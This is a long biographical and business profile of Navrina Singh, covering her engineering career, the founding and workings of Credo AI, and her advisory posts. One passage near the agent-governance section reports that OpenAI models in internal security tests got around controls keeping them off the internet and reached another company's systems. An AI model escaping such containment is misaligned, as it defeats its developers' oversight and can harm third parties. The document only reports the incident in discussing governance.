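# Navrina Singh: from engineering at Qualcomm and Microsoft to founding Credo AI

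## Who is Navrina Singh, and what did she do at Qualcomm and Microsoft?

Navrina Singh is an electrical engineer and product manager who founded Credo AI, a company that sells software for AI governance, in March 2020 and runs it as chief executive. Before that she spent about sixteen years at the chipmaker Qualcomm and then Microsoft, where her job was to help turn early AI technology into something businesses would pay for. Her career is of interest mainly because she worked on building and selling AI before she worked on controlling it, so some of what she now says about the failings of AI's builders comes from first-hand knowledge of her own profession.

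AI governance means the rules, records, checks and decisions by which an organisation controls how it builds, buys and uses AI. Suppose a retailer buys a program that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. Governance includes deciding whether to use the program and for which jobs, testing whether it marks down women or older people, finding out which hiring laws apply, recording the results and deciding who may switch it off. These tasks depend mostly on the use case, meaning one particular application of an AI system, and much less on the software itself. A language model that drafts the retailer's product descriptions carries little legal risk until the retailer uses it to sort applicants. Crowley (2025), in *ECE alum Navrina Singh named to Time100 AI*, mentions security weaknesses, breaches of regulation and unintended bias among the risks that a company has to find and manage.

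Governance is supposed to produce responsible AI, a term Singh uses for human-centred AI that performs well and is fair, transparent, safe and secure, private and auditable. The retailer's program would meet that description if it picked people who went on to do the job well, treated groups of applicants alike, kept their data safe, and kept enough records for an outsider to check how it had ranked them. In 2025, Singh said on the New York Stock Exchange's podcast Inside the ICE House that one of her goals was to eradicate the word "responsible", because responsibility ought to be part of how anybody builds AI.

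### Education

Singh earned an engineering degree from the College of Engineering in Pune, India, in 2001, a master's in electrical and computer engineering from the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 2003, and an MBA from the University of Southern California in 2013. By then she had worked at Qualcomm for about a decade. The years come from the UW–Madison College of Engineering's *Navrina Singh*, a 2019 profile accompanying an alumni award. Her first degree was in electronics and telecommunication, according to USC Marshall School of Business' *Navrina Singh*.

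She chose Wisconsin for its reputation in computer architecture, the design of processors and how their parts work together. The university also offered her a full scholarship as a teaching assistant in physics, a subject she did not want to give up. Teaching was among the hardest jobs she has had, and in her first year she "failed miserably", as she recalls in the Wisconsin Alumni Association's *Meet 2026 Luminary Award Winner Navrina Singh MS'03*. She went back over the material, worked on her English, and the next year won a Best Teaching Assistant award, which hangs in her office.

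### Qualcomm

She had a job lined up at Qualcomm in San Diego well before she finished her master's. She joined as a research and development engineer and worked on chips that let mobile phones send and receive data as well as voice. The UW–Madison College of Engineering also mentions work related to healthcare, smart electricity grids and cars. The published accounts don't name a particular chip or patent of hers, so people outside the company can't easily tell how much of that work was hers.

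Singh's engineering post was shorter than some summaries imply. The Wisconsin Alumni Association says she worked in research and development engineering for more than a decade. Stackforce's *Navrina Singh*, a career profile copied onto a recruitment service's site, lists only six years, from January 2004 to January 2010, followed by jobs in business development and product management. A copied profile is weak evidence, but a Qualcomm recruiting page from December 2011, *MEET OUR TEAM* (2011), supports the move into business development. It introduces "Navrina" as working on the business development side of the corporate research division. People in these jobs look for markets and partners for the laboratory's inventions.

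Paul Jacobs, the chief executive at the time, and Peggy Johnson, who ran global market development, then picked her to lead the company's global innovation programme. They must have done so before August 2014, when Microsoft (2014) announced that it had hired Johnson away. The copied profile dates the promotion to January 2012. That fits Singh's account in an interview, *Qualcomm on Building an Internal Startup-Venture Capital Ecosystem* (Ellison, 2016), where she recalls that Jacobs asked for a new initiative in 2011 and that it opened the following year as ImpaQt.

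ImpaQt tried to turn employees' ideas into products, and anyone in the company could submit one. An idea went through ideation, review and prototyping in about nine months, and the employee who proposed it stayed on the project throughout. Singh compared her team to an investor and the ideas to small start-ups. The team supplied money and a place to work, and looked for "product-market fit", or evidence that people wanted the product. Engineers then built a minimum viable product, the simplest version a customer could use, and Qualcomm either developed it further in-house or found a partner to take it to market. Singh's description of the programme in Qualcomm's *Innovation is not an "aha" moment!* (2015) focuses on the fear of failure, which she thought kept inventive people from trying. ImpaQt was meant to reduce that fear by giving them specialists to consult, sponsors, and help with prototypes.

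Singh's budget and staff were modest for a company of Qualcomm's size. The budget started at around $1 million and changed with the projects. Five people reported to her directly, and she could call on between 100 and 250 others, including engineers, business specialists and outside experts. She reported to the chief technology officer, Matt Grob. After the first year, her team made its requests for ideas more specific because it believed people invent better under constraints. It might ask for a way to monitor pregnancies in India, where connectivity is poor, using $100,000 and two people, rather than invite ideas about health care in general.

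Ellison reports two results. One was a surround-sound effect for smartphones, an idea from Robert Dessert, a retail product manager who cared about sound quality. ImpaQt gave him a team of engineers, who built a demonstration for Qualcomm's executives. Jacobs liked it enough to send the team to Peter Chou, then head of the phone maker HTC, and HTC put the effect into its One M9, which had two front-facing speakers. It took eight months to turn the idea into working technology.

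The other project was in robotics. The Robot Operating System, or ROS, is a set of software libraries that developers use to program robots. According to Singh, it had been available only on Intel's hardware. Qualcomm made an agreement with the Open Source Robotics Foundation to adapt the libraries to its Snapdragon processors, and Qualcomm (2015) announced in mid-2015 that they were ready. The credit to ImpaQt comes from Singh, who also claimed that Qualcomm quickly made significant gains on Intel in robotics but gave no figures. She counted both projects among the achievements of ImpaQt's first eighteen months. The programme opened in 2012, so the robotics work could have started in that period but could hardly have finished in it.

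At Qualcomm, Singh also helped organise the company's women engineers. The UW–Madison College of Engineering credits her with founding Qualcomm Women in Science and Engineering (QWISE), and UCSD-TV's *STEaM Connect Ascend Conference 2014* (2014) lists her as the group's director. QWISE offered its members talks, career advice, and a chance to meet senior executives and women from other technology companies. It celebrated its seventh anniversary in 2013, according to Qualcomm's *Celebrate QWISE's Birthday!* (2013), so it began in about 2006, when Singh was still a fairly junior engineer. That post, by Qualcomm engineer Renuka Parlapalli, does not mention who started the group, so the claim that Singh founded it rests only on UW–Madison's profile of her.

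### Microsoft

Microsoft recruited Singh to help "monetize early AI technologies", according to the UW–Madison College of Engineering. She worked on conversational AI, software that people can question in ordinary language. Mozilla Foundation's *Navrina Singh* gives her title as Director of Product Development for Artificial Intelligence, while the copied profile lists her as a principal or director-level product manager in the Cloud & AI division. Under either title, she was in charge of a product rather than the research behind it. According to the profile, she worked with engineering, science, design and marketing teams to decide what the product should do, in what order to add features, and how to license and sell it.

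The product let companies make their own customer-service chatbots, which Microsoft called virtual agents. Microsoft sold it as "software as a service", which customers use over the internet and pay for as they go. It was very probably Dynamics 365 Virtual Agent for Customer Service. Microsoft's announcements of that service do not name Singh, but it was the same kind of product for the same kind of customer, and Microsoft released it for public trial in April 2019, a few months before she left.

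Microsoft's *New! Dynamics 365 Virtual Agent for Customer Service is available for preview* explains the reasoning behind the service. Microsoft's own support chatbot dealt with millions of customers a month, and the company had helped build others for firms such as Macy's and HP. It had concluded that customers' satisfaction depended above all on how many topics a bot covered and how well. But the customer-service staff who knew the answers usually could not write code, so every correction had to go through a developer. The new service was meant to let staff make corrections without one.

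An analysis of past support cases showed the customer-service manager which questions took up the most staff time. The manager chose one, typed in a few examples of how customers might phrase it, and laid out the conversation in a graphical editor. When a customer wrote in, the bot recognised the topic and followed that layout, collecting details to use in later steps. According to Microsoft's *Overview of Dynamics 365 Virtual Agent for Customer Service April '19 release*, the bot could also act on the customer's behalf through links to the company's other systems, and it passed the customer to a human when it got stuck. Microsoft was still promising bots that could choose their own next question as a later improvement. The early AI that Singh had to sell was therefore much more scripted than the chatbots of the 2020s.

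### How long was she at the two companies?

The UW–Madison College of Engineering says Singh spent 13 years at Qualcomm, while the Mozilla Foundation says 12. The difference may come from an overlap of about nine months in the copied profile, which lists her Qualcomm jobs from January 2004 to October 2016 but has her starting at Microsoft in January 2016. The later date for the move seems more likely. Ellison was still describing her as Qualcomm's head of innovation in March 2016, and the programme for San Diego Startup Week 2016 (*Navrina Singh*) gives her the same title. If she moved in autumn 2016 and left Microsoft in August 2019, as the profile says, she spent nearly 13 years at Qualcomm and nearly three at Microsoft.

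That makes a little under sixteen years in all, or slightly more if she started at Qualcomm in 2003, straight after her degree. The figure "18+ years" often appears beside the names of the two companies, but in her biography for a 2023 conference, State of the Net's *Fireside chat featuring Navrina Singh with Renee Cummings*, it refers to her experience in business software, AI and mobile technology. That figure is reasonable if it includes her first years at Credo AI, but it is wrong as a count of her time at Qualcomm and Microsoft. USC Marshall School of Business comes close to making this mistake when it says she spent "nearly two decades" building products before Credo AI.

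Singh made an even larger claim in 2025, when she told Inside the ICE House that she had spent 20 years building AI products, at Microsoft and Qualcomm and then on the board of Mozilla. Twenty years is about the length of her career in technology, but the claim is hard to reconcile with her known early jobs, which were in wireless chips and business development. The first sign of AI work is at ImpaQt, which opened in 2012 and where the Mozilla Foundation says she worked with young companies in machine intelligence. Her full-time work on AI products began at Microsoft.

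### The turn towards responsible AI

The Wisconsin Alumni Association traces Singh's worry about the technology she was selling to her time at Microsoft, where she began to ask what responsible AI would look like and what its makers owed to everyone else. But when Singh was asked in 2025 what had inspired Credo AI, she declined to name a single moment and cited "a million little things" over her whole career. She said technologists had set aside responsibility and trust to pursue the technical tools for building and running models. She included herself, saying "we gravitated as builders" towards those tools.

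The accounts are compatible, and the second resembles a complaint she had made earlier. In 2016, well before she was selling governance software, she told Ellison that engineers get so absorbed in building that they forget who the customer is. Her later criticism is much the same, but it covers the public as well as the customer. The second account is still a founder's recollection, given while she was promoting the company whose founding it explains, and neither account describes a specific incident at Microsoft, such as a product that went wrong or a decision she opposed.

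A side project is better evidence of her interest at the time. She co-founded the Marketplace for Ethical and Responsible AI Tools (MERAT), which the Mozilla Foundation describes as a non-profit initiative for building, testing and deploying AI responsibly. It aimed to connect large corporations with start-ups that had tools for doing this. According to the copied profile, MERAT ran from January 2016 to January 2019, so she may have started it while she was still at Qualcomm. The profile also mentions a plan for a global index that organisations could use to measure their ethical practices, but none of her biographies reports that the index appeared. According to the same profile, she left Microsoft in August 2019, seven months before she started Credo AI.

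## How did Credo AI begin, and what does it do?

MERAT (spelled MERTA in some biographies), Singh's marketplace for responsible AI tools, seems to have ended before she started Credo AI. The copied career profile gives an end date for it, and the Mozilla Foundation was writing about it in the past tense by June 2020. Neither Singh nor Mozilla has said why it ended, whether any company found a tool through it, or whether Credo AI took over any of its work. Singh got to know Mozilla through MERAT and joined Mozilla's board that June.

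Credo AI addresses the same problem by selling its own tools instead of helping companies find other people's. According to the House Science Committee's hearing record, *Trustworthy AI* (2023), Singh told Congress that she founded the company in March 2020 mainly because of her own experience. As a girl in India who wanted to be an engineer, she had struggled against prejudice about her gender, and she feared that algorithms would build in the same prejudice. That explanation is more specific than the "million little things" she cited in 2025, though she gave both years after founding the company.

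### Founder or co-founder?

Early sources suggest that Singh co-founded Credo AI, though she is usually called its founder. Mozilla called her a co-founder in June 2020, and so did Singh in her own post about joining the board. The company came out of stealth in October 2021. Its press release, reprinted as AIwire's *Credo AI Emerges from Stealth to Help Organizations Build Ethical AI* (2021), credits the founding to Singh and Eli Chen, who had led engineering work at Netflix and Twitter, but gives Singh the title "founder and CEO". AI Business' *Credo AI raises $5.5m to build ethical AI governance platform* calls her co-founder. Credo AI (2022) named both people again in May 2022, but its 2024 funding announcement doesn't mention Chen.

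A third party, the venture studio AI Fund, helped to start Credo AI, which Mozilla described as "an AI Fund company". A venture studio is an investor that helps to set up the companies it funds. The AI researcher Andrew Ng founded AI Fund and has raised more than $370 million for it from backers such as Sequoia Capital and SoftBank. Andrew Ng's *AI Fund* describes the studio as a "minor co-founder" that recruits staff, checks that a market exists and helps build the first product. How much of this it did for Credo AI, and what share of the company it took in return, is not public. Even AI Fund has been inconsistent about Singh's title. AI Fund's *Credo AI* lists her alone as "CEO & Founder", while another version of the page has "CEO & Co-founder".

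### How the platform works

Credo AI's customers are mostly large organisations that already have data scientists to test their models and lawyers to read the regulations, but the two groups often can't use each other's work. A data scientist may not know whether any law limits the error rate they report, and a lawyer may not know which number would show that a model meets a legal duty to be "fair". The platform is meant to connect the two groups. *Prepared Testimony of Navrina Singh, Founder and CEO, Credo AI* (Singh, 2022) gives the fullest public description of how it does so.

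A customer starts by recording a use case, which states what the system is for, which models it relies on and who is responsible for it. The platform then attaches one or more policy packs, each of which turns a law, standard or company rule into a list of requirements. Some requirements are technical, such as testing the model for bias, and others are about process, such as getting a named person's approval. For the technical ones, the customer could use Credo AI Lens, an open-source program that tested models and datasets against them.

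The results go into governance artifacts, which are documents that record how the system was assessed. One kind is the model card, a short account of what a model is for and how well it performs. In *Written Statement of Navrina Singh*, Singh (2023) compared a full set of these documents to a report card for an AI system. She also described a newer kind, the AI Trust Report, which a start-up can show to prospective customers as evidence that it has its risks under control.

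Choosing the right test is the hard part, because "fair" has several meanings that call for different measurements. Singh described two of them to Congress. Parity of outcomes means that a system gives a benefit to different groups at similar rates, which suits a program that approves loans. Parity of performance means that a system is equally accurate for different groups. This suits a program that looks for tumours in scans, which should not find breast cancer equally often in men and women because it is more common in women. In 2022, Credo AI's data scientists worked with each customer to choose a test, so the company was selling advice as well as software.

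### A hiring tool in New York

If the retailer from earlier uses its program to rank applicants for jobs in New York City, it must follow the city's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023. The law requires an independent audit of the program for bias no more than a year before the retailer uses it. The retailer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the program. Credo AI has named the law as one reason companies need its product.

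The retailer would record the use case and attach a policy pack for the law. It would then need to supply the notice to applicants, the published summary and a set of selection rates. Suppose the program ranked 600 men and 400 women, and recommended 180 of the men and 84 of the women for interview. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, and dividing the lower by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.70. The city requires the same calculation for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women. It sets no minimum ratio, but a long-standing federal rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The retailer would then have to decide whether to change the program, investigate further or stop using it, and the platform would keep a record of the decision.

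None of this would satisfy the law by itself, because the auditor has to be independent of the employer and of the tool's maker. A test the retailer runs on its own program is only preparation for the audit, although a good record should make the auditor's job quicker.

Given a model and a dataset, the software can calculate the ratio the same way every time, and outsiders can check the method because Lens is open source. It can also show that a required document is missing or that nobody has approved a system. But much of the rest depends on information and judgments from the retailer that the software can't check. The retailer supplies the applicants' sex and race, and decides whether last year's applicants are a fair sample of this year's. It also describes how recruiters use the ranking, which matters because interviewing only the top ten applicants makes for a different system than reading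 every application.

Parity of performance would be even harder to test, because the retailer knows how well people did the job only if it hired them. Singh acknowledged that companies without clear standards were "left having to develop and justify their own measures". A retailer could therefore pick an easy test and pass it, though an auditor reading the record could at least see which test it had picked.

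Credo AI has since reduced how much customers have to enter by hand. In May 2025 it launched a link to Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's service for building AI applications. The platform gives developers the code for the tests their use case needs and automatically sends the results to the governance team. The company also sells a way to look for "shadow AI", AI that employees use without telling anyone. Both should make the records more complete, though customers still have to say what each system is for.

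### Who has paid for it?

Credo AI says it had raised $41.3 million by July 2024.

| Announced | Amount | Investors |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | $5.5 million, total to that date | Decibel, AI Fund, Village Global |
| May 2022 | $12.8 million (Series A) | Sands Capital (lead), Decibel, AI Fund |
| May 2023 | Undisclosed | Booz Allen Ventures |
| July 2024 | $21 million | CrimsoNox Capital, Mozilla Ventures, FPV Ventures and four earlier investors |

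The first two amounts come from the company's own releases. Singh (2022), in *Credo AI Announces $12.8M Series A Funding Round for Responsible AI*, identifies Decibel and AI Fund as the seed investors. Decibel's founder, Jon Sakoda, joined the board. Booz Allen (2023), a large US government contractor, announced its stake through its venture arm without giving a price, as Washington Technology's *Booz Allen invests in 'responsible' AI company* (2023) confirms. The three published amounts add up to $39.3 million, $2 million short of the company's total. Booz Allen's investment may account for the difference. The 2024 announcement lists CrimsoNox first but names no lead investor. The 2024 round appears to be the latest, and there were no reports of a sale as of early December 2026.

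Singh joined the Mozilla Foundation's board in June 2020. Mozilla's venture fund also invested in Credo AI, and Mozilla Ventures' *Credo AI Announces $21 Million in New Capital* (2024) dates the news of the investment to 30 July 2024. By 2025 a conference biography described her as a former board member. The month she left is not public, so it is unclear whether she was still on the board when the fund invested.

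### Customers and growth

When Credo AI launched in 2021, it described its main customers only as a big cloud provider, a Fortune 500 financial company and a big defence contractor. The next year it named Mastercard and the defence firm Northrop Grumman as customers. By 2024 it had added Booz Allen and Ruffalo Noel Levitz, which advises universities on admissions and fundraising. The 2024 announcement lists the consultancy McKinsey as a partner, while Crowley's 2025 article lists it as a client. Several of these companies have more than one relationship with Credo AI. Booz Allen owns part of it, and McKinsey agreed to bring Credo AI's software to its own clients.

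Mastercard is the best evidence that a large company uses the platform. Its data chief praised Credo AI in the 2022 funding release, and on Credo AI's current website a successor, Andrew Reiskind, credits the registers of AI systems and outside suppliers with helping Mastercard keep control of all its use cases. Customers' praise on a supplier's website is advertising, and Credo AI presents some of it carelessly. It says on its home page that customers comply with the rules ten times faster, and quotes the "Chief Data Scientist" of a firm called AdeptID to that effect. It also credits the same person with quotations that it attributes, further down the page, to Reiskind and to Microsoft's Sarah Bird.

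Growth figures also come from the company, directly or indirectly. Credo AI said in July 2024 that it had tripled its revenue that year and tripled its staff. In September 2025, Crowley reported that revenue had quadrupled in a year and that the number of customers had doubled. If both of Crowley's figures are right, the average customer was paying about twice as much as a year before, perhaps because large firms were putting more of their systems on the platform. But neither source gives revenue in dollars or the number of customers, and a small company can quadruple its revenue with a few big contracts.

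Credo AI's agreement with G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi, is more tentative than the publicity around it. G42 (2026) announced in February that the two companies had signed a memorandum of understanding at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, aiming to spread responsible AI across the "Global South". According to the announcement, they "will consider the design of" governance frameworks, risk-monitoring tools and training programmes. The announcement gives no price, deadline or first customer.

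### From models to agents

Singh used the G42 announcement to argue that governance matters more as AI begins to make decisions on its own. An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions. The retailer's ranking program gives a recruiter a list, but an agent could write to applicants, book interviews and reject everyone else. Testing the agent once on last year's applicants would miss a lot, because a message it sends or a database it opens later might cause harm.

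*Credo AI*, a note by the technology analyst firm Intellyx, reports that the company's platform now lets customers govern agents and also includes agents as helpers. Customers can register their agents much as they register other systems. Another product, Agent Governor, was still a "research preview" in September 2026.

That month Credo AI also added AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, to its platform. The standard covers six areas, including security, safety and reliability. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, certification starts with tests by AIUC, which owns the standard. AIUC gives the agent hostile inputs to check for faults such as leaking data or misusing its tools. An audit of the evidence follows. Credo AI's software can help a customer prepare for certification, but it can't replace the testing or the audit. The announcement called AIUC-1 the world's first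 standard for AI agents, but arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry in a catalogue of software quality standards, describes it as an "attempt" at such a standard and warns that a single small company is behind it.

Credo AI opened its announcement with an incident at OpenAI. During internal security tests, OpenAI's models had got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and reached systems belonging to another company, Hugging Face. The incident is a good argument for checking agents but a weaker one for Credo AI's kind of checking, because a register of agents and a list of requirements would not have contained those models, though better isolation might have. It also fits poorly with the claim in Credo AI's *The AI Trust Summit 2026*, the invitation to its October 2026 conference, that governing what AI systems do "isn't a research problem, it's an enterprise one", because the failure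 happened in the developer's own tests, before any business customer was involved.

### Rankings and rivals

The ranking Credo AI cites most often is the Forrester Wave, in which the research firm Forrester compares suppliers of one type of software. In the 2025 edition for AI governance, Credo AI was one of ten suppliers and got the highest possible score on 12 criteria, including vision and innovation. Spotlight's *The Forrester Wave™* lists only two "Leaders", Credo AI and IBM. The ranking is better evidence than the company's own claims, but a top score on one criterion did not make a supplier a Leader. Monitaur, a smaller rival that concentrates on insurers, also got the highest possible score for vision, but Forrester rated it one level down, as a "Strong Performer". Forrester left out OneTrust and ModelOp, which also sell AI governance software, partly because too few of its clients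 had them in mind, according to Spotlight.

Fast Company magazine put Credo AI sixth in the applied AI category of its Most Innovative Companies list for 2026. The company's home page labels this "#6 Overall Rank", which is misleading, since the magazine honoured 720 companies across 59 sectors and regions in addition to its main list of 50.

Credo AI now competes with established data companies that are adding AI governance to their existing products, and with newer firms that are starting with AI agents. *Collibra acquires Munich's trail ML to automate AI governance* (Stan, 2026) reported in October that Collibra, another of Forrester's Strong Performers, had bought the Munich start-up trail ML to automate compliance with the EU's AI Act. *WhiteMatter raises USD $20 million to govern AI agents* (Bacudo, 2026) reported in November that WhiteMatter, one of the newer firms, claimed to manage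 2.25 million agents for its customers and to have increased its revenue fivefold in six months. These figures, like Credo AI's, are self-reported.

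## Which advisory posts and honours has she held, and what did they involve?

Alongside her work at Credo AI, Singh has advised the US government, sat on the board of the Mozilla Foundation and joined expert groups at several international organisations. As a Mozilla board member she helped run the foundation, while most of her other posts were only advisory. Her government post is the best documented because the committee she sat on published its reports and meeting minutes.

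### The US government's AI advisory committee

The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) advises the US president and the National AI Initiative Office, which coordinates federal work on AI. The government does not have to follow its advice. Congress called for the committee in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The Secretary of Commerce chooses the members after consulting the White House science office and the heads of five other departments and agencies, including Defense and State. NIST, the US standards agency, handles the committee's administration.

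Anyone could nominate a candidate for the first committee, and NAIAC's *Year 1 Report* (2023) records 487 nominations. Candidates had to be US citizens, disclose their finances and pass security and conflict-of-interest checks. Members served three-year terms without pay. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee* (14 April 2022) lists the first members. Twelve of the 27, including Singh, came from technology companies such as Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. Most of the others worked for universities or non-profits.

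The committee split into five working groups, and each member joined two. Singh joined the groups on trustworthy AI and international cooperation. NAIAC's first annual report, in May 2023, had 14 objectives and 24 recommended actions. The first action was to support wider use of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance on identifying, measuring and managing AI risks. NAIAC wanted at least three federal agencies to try the framework and report within a year on what they had learned. It also wanted the government to promote the framework abroad.

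Wider use of the framework would probably help Credo AI, whose software helps companies follow such standards. Under NAIAC's ethics rules, members had to stay out of discussions and votes on matters in which they or their companies had a financial interest, unless an exception or a waiver applied. The report gives only the committee's consensus, so readers can't tell what Singh argued for or whether she took part in the decision to recommend the framework. But the framework had many other supporters, including members of Congress and civil rights organisations, and the committee would very likely have recommended it without her.

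Four members added a statement arguing that the US should put civil and human rights ahead of corporate concerns. One of them was Liz O'Sullivan, whose company also sold software for managing AI risks. Singh did not sign the statement or add one of her own. Most members did neither, so this is weak evidence of her views.

President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, contained much of what NAIAC had asked for. NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) matched the committee's recommendations to parts of the order, such as a chief AI officer in each agency and the use of NIST's framework in several departments. This overlap does not prove that the recommendations led to those provisions. For example, the order launched a pilot of a national AI research resource, which NAIAC had recommended but a separate task force had planned.

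President Trump cancelled the order in January 2025, but at least one of the changes remained. Agencies still had to have a chief AI officer in July 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review by the US government's audit office, GAO.

### Her part in the committee's work

By April 2024 Singh was co-chair of NAIAC's working group on international collaboration. The other chair was Victoria Espinel, who heads the software industry's trade association, BSA. According to NAIAC's *Meeting Minutes* (2024) for 22 February, the group planned to produce work on five subjects:

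- cooperation with allies on AI standards
- international policies on the use of AI in law enforcement
- international standards for generative AI
- help for emerging economies in building up their AI capacity
- responsible use of AI by humanitarian organisations

At the same meeting, the group held a panel on AI in Latin America and the Caribbean. The four speakers pointed out that Europe and China had recently made large investments in the region and suggested that US organisations build closer relationships there.

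The recommendation closest to Singh's role dates from August 2023, when NAIAC advised the government to ensure that international AI summits included representatives of emerging economies, or to approach those countries directly if it could not. NAIAC issued the advice in the whole committee's name, and it is unclear whether Singh wrote any of it or was already a co-chair. NAIAC's *Archived Information* (2025) lists 19 recommendations up to January 2025, and only this one has an international title. NAIAC therefore seems to have made no formal recommendation on the group's five planned subjects in the eleven months after the February meeting.

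Federal agencies have to list the ways they use AI, but they could leave out common commercial products and sensitive law-enforcement work. In February 2024, NAIAC's law-enforcement subcommittee proposed narrowing both exemptions and called for federal law-enforcement agencies to publish rules for using high-risk AI. Singh voted for all three proposals, two of them subject to edits, and nobody voted against. Ashley Llorens of Microsoft stepped aside from the vote on commercial products. Singh advises companies to do much the same as these proposals asked of the government, and Credo AI's customers also start by listing their use cases.

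NAIAC then prepared a report for the next administration. NAIAC's *Meeting Agenda* (2024) lists a discussion of a draft in San Diego in October 2024. The final discussion and vote took place online on 28 January 2025, in a meeting that NAIAC's *DRAFT Agenda* (2025) scheduled for only an hour.

The committee approved ten priorities, according to FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump*. They covered AI literacy, the workforce, education, health, government, governance, law enforcement, science, small business and "AI for the American people". The proposal closest to Singh's business was for a way to test and assess AI systems, modelled on FedRAMP, the government's programme for checking the security of cloud services. FedScoop names the members who led the work on literacy and the workforce but does not mention Singh. None of the ten priorities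 was specifically about international cooperation, her group's subject.

### Is she still a member of NAIAC?

Singh was a member of NAIAC in May 2024, and a three-year term that began in April 2022 would have ended in April 2025. It is unclear whether the government renewed it. NIST's page *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, last updated in July 2026, doesn't list the members, and NIST gives out their names only on request.

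NAIAC still exists. In September 2025 GAO listed it as one of ten federal groups that oversee or advise on AI, and in July 2026 NIST was still accepting nominations to it. But it had no meetings scheduled then, so even a current member might have had little to do.

Her biographies don't establish whether she is still on NAIAC. Hathaway (2026), in *Navrina Singh receives Wisconsin Alumni Association Luminary Award*, and the International Association of Privacy Professionals, in its profile *Navrina Singh*, both say she "serves" on it. But both also use the present tense for her work with a UN body that finished in 2024, so their wording was probably out of date. Hathaway's article is a version of one by the alumni association, so those two are not independent. Unless NIST confirms a renewal, the safest wording is that Singh joined NAIAC in 2022 for a three-year term.

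### The Mozilla boards

On 22 June 2020, Mitchell Baker announced Singh's appointment to the board of directors of the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox web browser (Mozilla, 2020). The foundation had begun looking for new directors early that year. It wanted people who shared its values and had useful expertise, particularly in AI, and it also wanted more global representation. Baker said the foundation received over 100 recommendations and self-nominations, made a shortlist and held long conversations with candidates. Baker cited Singh's experience with start-ups, new technology and diversity programmes, and her work with partners in China, India and Japan.

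Singh explained her reasons the same day in a post for Mozilla (2020). She had used Firefox for 15 years and admired Mozilla's 2018 additions to its manifesto, which she took as a commitment to equal access to the internet. This mattered to her because she had grown up in India in the 1990s with limited access to opportunities abroad. But her main reason for joining was to help Mozilla's leaders in "pursuing more trustworthy Artificial Intelligence". She thought Mozilla's practice of opening its products and decisions to inspection would also work well for AI.

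Her role on the board is much less clear. According to several biographies, she was "guiding their trustworthy AI charter", which could mean anything from drafting policy to attending board meetings. Mozilla's directors also sit on committees or work with senior staff on special projects, but neither the announcement nor Mozilla's list of directors links Singh to a particular committee or project.

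Mozilla Foundation's *Sisi ni nani*, the Swahili version of its "who we are" page, lists Singh as a former director. She probably left the board between May 2023 and January 2025. Her biography in NAIAC's 2023 report still listed her as a member, while Credo AI's *Our Ethos*, which refers to "President Biden", describes her as a previous director.

She also sat on the board of Mozilla.ai, a company that Mozilla set up in 2023 to build trustworthy, open-source AI. IAPP also describes this post in the past tense, but doesn't give dates or say what she did there.

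### The UN, the OECD and the World Economic Forum

The Wisconsin Alumni Association and USC Marshall School of Business describe Singh as an adviser to the "UN AI Advisory board". They presumably mean the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that the UN Secretary-General appointed in October 2023 to study how countries could govern AI together. The group published an interim report that December and its final report in September 2024.

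Singh was not a member of the UN body. When its members briefed NAIAC in May 2024, NAIAC's *FINAL Meeting Agenda* (2024) listed the speakers as James Manyika of Google, the social scientist Alondra Nelson and the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill. Manyika was also NAIAC's vice chair, so the two groups were linked without Singh. The UN body consulted many outside experts, and she may have been one. If so, "consulted expert" would be more accurate than "adviser", which readers could easily take to mean a formal appointment.

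Her role at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that develops shared policies and standards, is easier to confirm. OECD.AI's *Navrina Singh* lists her among the business members of ONE AI, the organisation's network of AI experts. Credo AI says she belongs to the network's group on AI risk and accountability. These experts advise the OECD but don't speak for it or vote on behalf of a country.

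The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, had named Singh a Young Global Leader by June 2020. The programme selects people under 40. She also sat on the Forum's "future council" for AI, a group of experts that discussed policy and regulation. Her biography in NAIAC's 2023 report describes her council membership in the past tense but still calls her a Young Global Leader.

### Professional and university boards

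The IAPP, which trains and certifies people who work in privacy and AI governance, lists Singh as a member of its AI Governance Center Board for 2025–2026. She spoke at its AI governance conferences in 2023, 2024 and 2025, on subjects including how company boards should oversee AI and how to manage several sets of regulations through one programme. The board post is closer to her business than the others, since many IAPP members do the kind of work that Credo AI's software supports.

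Several of her other posts date from before Credo AI's founding or soon after it. By June 2020 she had served on the industry advisory board of UW–Madison's College of Engineering, according to Mozilla. She had also been on the boards of two smaller organisations, Stella Labs and the Alliance for Empowerment, and on the technology council of FIRST, which runs robotics competitions for young people. She has also moderated a panel at a NIST workshop.

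### Personal honours

| Year | Honour | Giver | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Early Career Award | UW–Madison College of Engineering | Her career after graduation, then at Qualcomm and Microsoft |
| By June 2020 | Young Global Leader | World Economic Forum | Work on new technologies and on diversity and inclusion |
| 2025 | TIME100 AI | TIME magazine | Influence in AI, as head of Credo AI |
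| 2026 | Luminary Award | Wisconsin Alumni Association | Leadership, discovery, progress and service |

The reason given for Singh's Young Global Leader title comes from her biography in NAIAC's 2023 report, not from the World Economic Forum. Baker also mentions that Singh was on a Business Insider list of top Americans changing the world, but doesn't explain why.

Two of the four honours come from Singh's old university and its alumni association, which compared her with other graduates, not with others in AI governance. Hathaway explains that the Luminary Award is open only to alumni who graduated at least 15 years ago, and Singh had finished her master's degree 23 years earlier.

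The TIME list covers a wider field, but it is an unranked selection of 100 people the magazine's editors consider influential in AI. In describing this honour, the World Economic Forum's *Navrina Singh* calls her "one of the Top 100 AI Leaders in the World", which sounds more like a ranking of ability or achievement.

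## What does she argue about how AI should be governed?

Singh wants companies to test their AI systems for as long as they use them, choose tests that suit each use, and publish the results. In 2022 and 2023 she asked Congress to require companies to publish them, and by 2023 she also wanted a federal regulator with power over foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build on. In her articles from 2025 and 2026, she gives companies much the same advice but doesn't repeat either request to Congress.

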